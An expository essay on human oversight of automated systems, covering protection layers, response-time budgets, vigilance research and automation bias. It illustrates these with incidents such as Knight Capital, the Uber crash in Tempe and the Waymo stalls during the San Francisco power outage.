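A chemical plant normally has several layers of protection between a fault and a disaster. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator tries to correct the problem, for example by cutting the feed. This layer depends on a person, and reactor designers generally don't rely on people to act in the first minutes of an emergency.

If the pressure keeps rising, a safety instrumented system automatically shuts the process down. Its sensors measure the pressure, its own logic compares the reading with a fixed limit, and its valves close if the reading exceeds that limit. In a common arrangement, the valves need power to stay open, so they close if the power cable is cut.

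If that fails too, a relief valve opens. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, so it works without power, software or people. The valve may send the tank's contents to a flare, which burns them off. Containment is meant to hold whatever still gets out. Around a storage tank it may be a low wall, and around many reactors it is a building of thick concrete lined with steel.

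Layer-of-protection analysis puts numbers on this arrangement. The engineer estimates how often a fault will occur and multiplies by the chance that each layer fails to deal with it. Take a fault that occurs 0.1 times a year, an operator who fails 1 time in 10, and an automatic trip that fails 1 time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

This works out to one accident every 10,000 years, before counting the relief valve and the containment. The automatic trip is the better safeguard here, because it makes accidents a hundred times rarer and the operator makes them ten times rarer. But the operator also handles nine out of ten faults before they reach the trip, so the trip has to act only about once a century.

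The chance that a trip fails when it is needed depends on how often the plant tests it. Suppose its valve jams once in 50 years on average, and nobody can tell until someone tests it. If the plant tests it every year, a jammed valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the trip is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1 per cent of the time. If the plant tests it only every four years, the trip is out of action 4 per cent of the time, and the accidents it is meant to prevent become four times as common.

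Multiplying the chances is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share one pressure sensor, which is dead 1 time in 200 and so accounts for half of the trip's failures. When the sensor is dead, no alarm sounds and no trip occurs. The chance that both layers fail rises from 0.001 to about 0.0055, and the accident rate rises to 0.00055 a year, or one every 1,800 years. In the worst case, the operator fails every time the trip does and so adds no protection, which makes the rate 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year.

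Separate sensors help, but the layers may still share a power supply, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each. An attacker can also defeat several layers on purpose. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

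### DuPont La Porte

At 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, began to warn of high pressure in equipment inside a manufacturing building. Liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, had got into the piping. The operators didn't realise this, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, which Perez quotes. They blamed a familiar problem, a build-up of condensate in the vent pipes that they believed was mostly water. Workers went to drain the pipes as they would have done for water, and the release killed four people.

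The accident at La Porte is more worrying because the familiar explanation was a reasonable guess. Another crew with the same experience would quite likely have made the same mistake. Using a figure of 1 failure in 10 means treating the operator as a component that fails at random, in which case a second operator would probably catch what the first one missed.

An operator can also make a fault worse, as the workers did by draining the pipes and as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979 by cutting back the emergency cooling. The calculation omits this possibility and counts an operator's failure only as a failure to help, like that of a jammed trip valve, which leaves the fault as it was.

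Some plants have no alarm to warn operators. In 2004, a corroded underground pipe leaked petroleum gas into the basement of a Glasgow factory that had no gas detectors, and the building exploded. Perez points out that a shutdown triggered by a signal won't happen if the signal never comes.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. Because the train had stopped, it looked safe.

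Hand brakes, which work mechanically and stay on without power, should hold a train parked on a slope. The engineer set too few of them. He tested whether they would hold but left the locomotive's air brakes on, so he couldn't tell that the hand brakes were too weak by themselves. The air brakes depended on a compressor in the one locomotive still running.

Later that night the locomotive caught fire. The firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. According to Perez, air then slowly leaked from the brakes, and the train began to roll just before one in the morning. It derailed in the centre of the town about 15 minutes later, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

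Turning off a burning engine is almost always right, but here the engine was helping to keep the train still. Engineers design many chemical plants and reactors so that losing power moves them towards a safe state. The train at Nantes was not safe when it stopped, and losing power made it more dangerous. Regulators responded by concentrating on what railways must do with a train after it has stopped. Canada's transport ministry, for example, ordered railways to stop leaving locomotives unattended on main track when they were coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

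### Who may order a stop

Anyone may stop an escalator, but the law lets fewer people order a refinery shutdown, because a botched one can cause the release it was meant to prevent. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which protects them but does not stop the plant. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

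Government inspectors often have limited power to stop a plant. Perez explains that a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable. European law is stricter. The Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires governments to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Such powers are useful against a plant that has been unsafe for months, but far too slow when a tank will burst in ten minutes.

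California changed its rules for refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. The new rules, in force since October 2017, require employers to give every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

Letting contractors recommend a shutdown and operators carry it out is a good division of labour. A contractor on a ladder may be the first to see a leaking pipe, while the operator knows in what order to close the valves. The operator also doesn't have to wait for a manager's permission, which matters because a shutdown is expensive and a manager may hesitate. But if the operator is sure the leak is just water, the rule gives the contractor no way to stop the unit.

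## Time: can a person act before the harm is done?

An operator with full authority to shut down a plant can still be too late. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. A person can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + the machine's response time < time budget

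Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, when a broken-down lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead. Braking hard, the car needs about 75 metres to stop, so the brakes have to take hold within the first 125 metres. The car covers that distance in about 4.2 seconds, which is how long the driver has to act.

Suppose the driver needs one second to notice the lorry, one second to realise that it isn't moving, half a second to choose braking over swerving and half a second to reach the pedal. The brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, for a total of 3.2 seconds, and the car stops about 30 metres short of the lorry. If the driver spends two seconds looking at a phone first, the total is 5.2 seconds and the car hits the lorry at about 70 km/h.

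An alarm can help a person notice a problem sooner, and a message that identifies the fault can help them understand it sooner, but neither helps if the machine responds too slowly.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

Imagine two groups of 100 drivers, all with a time budget of six seconds. In the first group, everyone takes four seconds to respond. In the second, 99 drivers take two seconds and one, who has fallen asleep, takes 30. The second group has a faster average response, about 2.3 seconds, but the only crash.

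Real response times are lopsided in the same way. Nobody can respond much faster than average, because seeing and moving take a minimum time, but a distracted or confused person can take many times longer. A designer who plans for a typical response therefore leaves out the people most likely to crash. Boeing planned this way when it relied on 737 MAX pilots to respond in four seconds.

### How long drivers take to take over

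Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The response time ran from an alert, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different experimental conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which does not include the variation between individual drivers within each condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

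The table shows how much longer drivers took, on average, when experimenters changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Visual alert only | Alert with sound | 1.41 seconds* |
| Long time budget | Short time budget | 1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | No device in the hands | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 seconds* |
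| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 second |
| No alert | Alert | 0.58 seconds |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | No other task | 0.29 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget, but this delay is probably harmless because they use the spare time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. The delay from using a handheld device is more worrying, because it equals about half the overall average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

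These figures are probably too optimistic for real roads. Many participants took over several times in the same experiment, and practice made them faster. The averages also left out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, although this could also make people react more slowly than they would on a road.

A fast response may also be dangerous, as some of the studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered too hard. The studies usually measured the time until the driver first touched the controls, so the averages do not include the time needed to finish the manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how much time would be safe, because collisions depend on the extreme cases.

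### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and must make it more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. Normally it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre.

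The car keeps driving itself during those ten seconds, and may slow down. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, because a driver with only ten seconds' warning of a broken-down lorry could easily be too late. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and needs about another 160 metres to stop at the gentle rate that the regulation normally requires.

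Some drivers will need more than ten seconds to take over, although that is nearly four times the average that Zhang and colleagues found, and one earlier review they cite considered it an adequate time budget. Suppose individual take-over times average three seconds and follow a typical lopsided curve (a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds). About 1 driver in 370 would then take more than ten seconds. If a million cars each issued one transition demand a day, about 2,700 drivers a day would take too long.

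For those drivers, the regulation sensibly requires the car to stop by itself. It also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, from the last 30 seconds. The car's own screens must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the car issues a transition demand, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

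The arrangement is weakest when the car itself breaks down, because drivers could then have the least time to take over when they are most needed. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The regulation then requires only that the system "shall aim at" a safe handover.

Governments have amended the regulation several times since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises one of the later supplements, which mainly restricts lane changes, and lists no change to the ten seconds. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

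### Half an hour without operators

To allow for the time people need to respond, nuclear engineers commonly follow the 30-minute rule. When they analyze a reactor's safety, they don't count on anything operators do in the first half hour after an accident begins. The designers have to show that automatic systems alone can keep the core safe for that long, though operators may still act sooner.

The period varies between countries and reactor designs. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times for operators to diagnose an event and carry out an action. The safety analysis can count on that action only if designers have allowed at least this much time.

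Operators need most of the half hour to work out what has gone wrong, since turning a switch takes only seconds. In a reactor accident, many alarms may sound at once and several different faults can produce the same readings, so operators have to work through their procedures and check one instrument against another.

Automatic protection gives operators this time by doing the urgent work first. If instruments detect a loss of pressure or water, it shuts down the reactor and starts emergency pumps. By the end of the half hour, the reactor's heat output has fallen to about 2 per cent of full power, so the operators take over a slower and easier problem than the initial one.

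The 30-minute rule does not stop operators from stepping in too early. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a stuck valve.

Some aircraft need automatic protection for a similar reason. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 200 metres a second, close a gap of eight kilometres in 20 seconds. If one is a drone, its operator also has to wait for data to reach the ground and for commands to travel back. In *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), a National Academies workshop report, Marcie Langelier of the US Navy said the Navy planned to put automatic collision avoidance on board its Triton drone because of these delays. The drone would avoid the other aircraft first, then inform its operator as soon as possible.

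### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. These findings come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

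Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

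In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges and about four million trades. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

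Knight had almost an hour and a half after the first sign of trouble to find the fault before it cost anything. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the trades piling up when the market opened, but understanding them took a long time. The trades appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they were coming from. Staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

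Knight's staff could have stopped the losses from growing without understanding the fault, by disconnecting the program from the market. This would have disrupted customers' orders and left Knight with the shares it had already traded, but it would have cost far less than letting the program run. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

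Knight also had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block further orders. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades appeared, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it.

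Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a working automatic limit of $2 million would have tripped in about one second, and a limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive financial exposure.

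### Ways to gain time

An earlier warning lengthens the time budget. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio links between cars so that drivers have enough time to take over. At Knight, a proper alert at 8:01 would have given staff 89 minutes before the market opened. But some dangers give no earlier sign, such as a tyre that bursts without warning, and a longer-range sensor cannot help with those.

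Slowing the machine also gives a person more time. A car at 60 km/h takes six seconds to cover 100 metres, and one at 120 km/h takes three. The original version of Regulation 157 allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h. But slowing a machine does not slow a danger from outside it, such as a missile approaching a ship.

An automatic hold keeps a system safe while a person decides what to do next. A trading program can stop sending orders when it reaches a limit, and a reactor can shut down and cool itself. A hold is usually the best of the three options because it works even if the person is slow or never responds. But it requires a safe state the system can reach and stay in. A car that cannot reach the hard shoulder, for example, may have to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

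## Attention: can a person keep watch over machines that rarely fail?

A driver who hears an alert knows to take over, but a supervisor who gets no alert has to notice the fault unaided, perhaps after months in which nothing went wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, is the classic account of why it is so hard for people to keep watch over machines that rarely fail. Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to, so the operator still has to do the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

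People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down a number without taking it in.

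Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. Companies usually install a computer because it decides faster than a person and uses more information, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is difficult partly because unused skills fade and the operator has no up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must step in within seconds has no time for that. Something has probably gone wrong already, so the supervisor also needs more skill than usual, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did.

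Automation can make a plant safer overall even if its operators miss a larger share of faults. Suppose a plant run by hand has 100 dangerous faults in ten years and its operators miss 5 per cent of them, causing five accidents. If automation cuts the faults to ten and the bored operators now miss 30 per cent, there are three accidents.

### What the experiments found

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a plain clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and participants had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 per cent in the second. The miss rate then rose only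 slightly, to 28 per cent in the last half hour.

These results are milder than Bainbridge's wording suggests, since people still caught more than 70 per cent of the jumps after two hours. But Mackworth's signals came every two and a half minutes on average, and people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

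Most supervisors also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people a simplified flight simulator, in which they steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5 or about 56 per cent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. The people with the changing system caught 82 per cent of its failures, while those with the constant system caught 33 per cent.

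Psychologists call this complacency, meaning that people check an automatic system too little because it usually works. The word is a little unfair, because participants who had nothing to do except watch the engine gauges caught nearly all the failures. The busy participants had to divide their attention, and it was natural to give less of it to a system that behaved consistently. Crews of Patriot missile batteries also supervise a largely automatic system and face the same temptation, with much worse consequences.

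Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. A designer could therefore keep supervisors more alert by leaving the choice to them, but would give up some of the improvement in routine performance.

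Laboratory tasks cannot reproduce the rarity of real failures. Even at its more reliable setting, the automatic system in the 1993 experiment missed about two faults every ten minutes. Studying a system that fails once a year would take years, and each participant would provide only one observation of how a person reacts to a first failure. Participants also know they are in an experiment, which probably makes them more attentive than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

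A few researchers have followed supervisors at work for longer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the job more stimulating, but they still doubted that their work mattered. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors missed, and they read the conversations afterwards, so they had no emergencies to respond to. Still, it suggests that attention may fade for reasons a two-hour test would not reveal, and the same boredom could affect people who approve a software agent's requests all day.

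### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, as reconstructed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

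| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
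| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still delaying | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Turned the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false stops, and the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

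The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, at one point for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, with the grip police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds. An operator watching the road would have had about four and a half seconds from the moment of detection to brake, which is more than most drivers need. By the time the actual operator looked up, even instant full braking would have been slightly too late to stop the car.

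Uber had removed some of the protection against an inattentive operator. Until the previous autumn, each test car carried a second employee, who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, and this let the company put more cars on the road. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

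A camera was also filming the operator, but Uber's managers seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever looked at hers. In the 11 months to February 2018, the managers' checks caught 18 operators using phones against the rules. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Uber should have realized from so many violations in so few checks that the problem was widespread.

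The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She broke a clear rule, but she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The experiments on complacency suggest that many people in her position would have stopped watching closely, with or without a phone.

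### One supervisor for many machines

Operators of commercial robotaxis have no employee in the car at all, and one remote worker may serve dozens of cars. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure of how many machines one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = time a machine runs unattended ÷ time it then needs help + 1

If a machine runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 57/3 + 1 = 20. While the first machine runs by itself, the person has time to help 19 other machines.

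This is a maximum because it assumes each request arrives just as the previous one ends. Real requests bunch together. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and help that takes three minutes on average, 20 machines sharing one person would each wait about nine minutes for help. With ten machines, the wait falls to about two minutes. If all 20 need help at the same moment, the last one waits 57 minutes.

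On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

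The local transportation authority, the SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

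Waymo (2026) has since disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road, the agents could give each an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. That may be enough on a normal day. But if 1,500 cars needed help at once and each request took one minute, the last car would wait about 21 minutes, even with all 70 agents handling only those requests.

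Outsiders cannot tell how much slack there is without knowing how often the cars ask for help. Seven companies refused to disclose this to a US senator, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office's report discusses connection delays at length. Waymo's average 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 to agents abroad. Such delays could be dangerous if someone were steering a car remotely, but a long queue is a much bigger problem when an agent is answering a question from a stopped car.

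Hiring more agents would help only up to a point. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot contact an agent. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them mattered. Getting that order right is difficult for a system that treats each car separately, according to a post at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

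Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars make. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it told the city that it now ranks requests by urgency. Reducing requests is sensible because the rule for a dark junction is simple, and a thousand cars should not all need a person to confirm it. But the next event that makes many cars ask for help at once may be one that Waymo hasn't anticipated, such as smoke or a flood, so the cars also need somewhere safe to wait. Aurora designs its driverless trucks for this. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

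Fan-out also depends on the machine detecting when it needs help. The remote worker can then ignore it until it sends an alert, and doesn't have to watch a screen for hours. This works for handover but is almost useless for catching errors the machine has not detected. The car in Tempe sounded its first alert a fifth of a second before it hit the woman, and until then a remote worker with 42 other cars would not have known she was there.

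### Remedies for inattention

Driver monitoring is the most direct remedy. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It would probably have responded to several of the operator's glances in Tempe, seven of which lasted at least three seconds. Such a system can detect where people are looking but not whether they are thinking about what they see. It is still well worth having, because a driver looking at a phone has almost no chance of noticing a pedestrian.

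Another option is to plant test faults for supervisors to find. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The airport method largely avoids this problem because the X-ray machine keeps working normally during the test. The method is much harder to use in a moving car, where a driver who brakes hard for a fake pedestrian may cause a crash.

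Rotation has good experimental support. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. Few employers rotate people that often. Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, while Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks. Long shifts may be less harmful for staff who mainly answer requests. Frequent rotation is also harder with a complicated process than in Mackworth's clock test, because each new supervisor has to find out what the process is doing. If that takes 15 minutes, half-hour turns would need a long overlap.

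Manual practice preserves the skill to take over, though it does little for attention. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. A simulator cannot be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job. Employers who automated to save labour may find that hard to accept.

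For failures that become dangerous within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, rather than any of these remedies. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

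## Judgement: does the person's intervention improve the outcome?

A supervisor who notices a problem in time still has to decide whether the machine is wrong. The supervisor can err by accepting a wrong action or by overruling a right one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. For example, a supervisor who trusts the machine less will catch more of its mistakes but also block more of its correct actions.

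Suppose a supervisor catches 80 per cent of a machine's wrong actions and overrules 2 per cent of its right ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 actions.

| How often the machine is right | Errors without a supervisor | Wrong actions missed | Right actions overruled | Errors with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 100 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

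The same supervisor prevents most of a mediocre machine's errors but more than doubles the errors of a good one. This count treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a machine's error kills someone, while wrongly overruling the machine only wastes a sheet of steel, the supervisor is worth having in both cases.

### Accepting a wrong action

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Those students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

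Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka reports in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

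The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The students with the aid were right to use it, but they should have kept looking at the gauges.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed by about a third, from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is probably worth doing, but in this experiment awareness reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

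Professionals make the same mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which airline pilots saw a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Nearly all shut down the engine, though the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not justify a shutdown.

Radiologists also did badly in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, a high error rate for a medical product,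 but so many errors should have made the readers more suspicious.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, marked each piece of advice with a coloured traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of its accuracy. Together with a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy, the traffic light raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. A warning about a particular answer is probably more useful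 than a general warning to be careful, though the warnings in this trial relied on other AI models.

### Overruling a right action

People also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right only 76 per cent of the time, less often than if they had always agreed with the model.

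Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both errors in ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and the person's first judgement conflicted with it in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

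People disagreed with the AI in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People changed about 14 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10 of the wrong ones. On these averages, people alone would be right 69 per cent of the time, people with advice about 73 per cent, and the AI alone 77 per cent.

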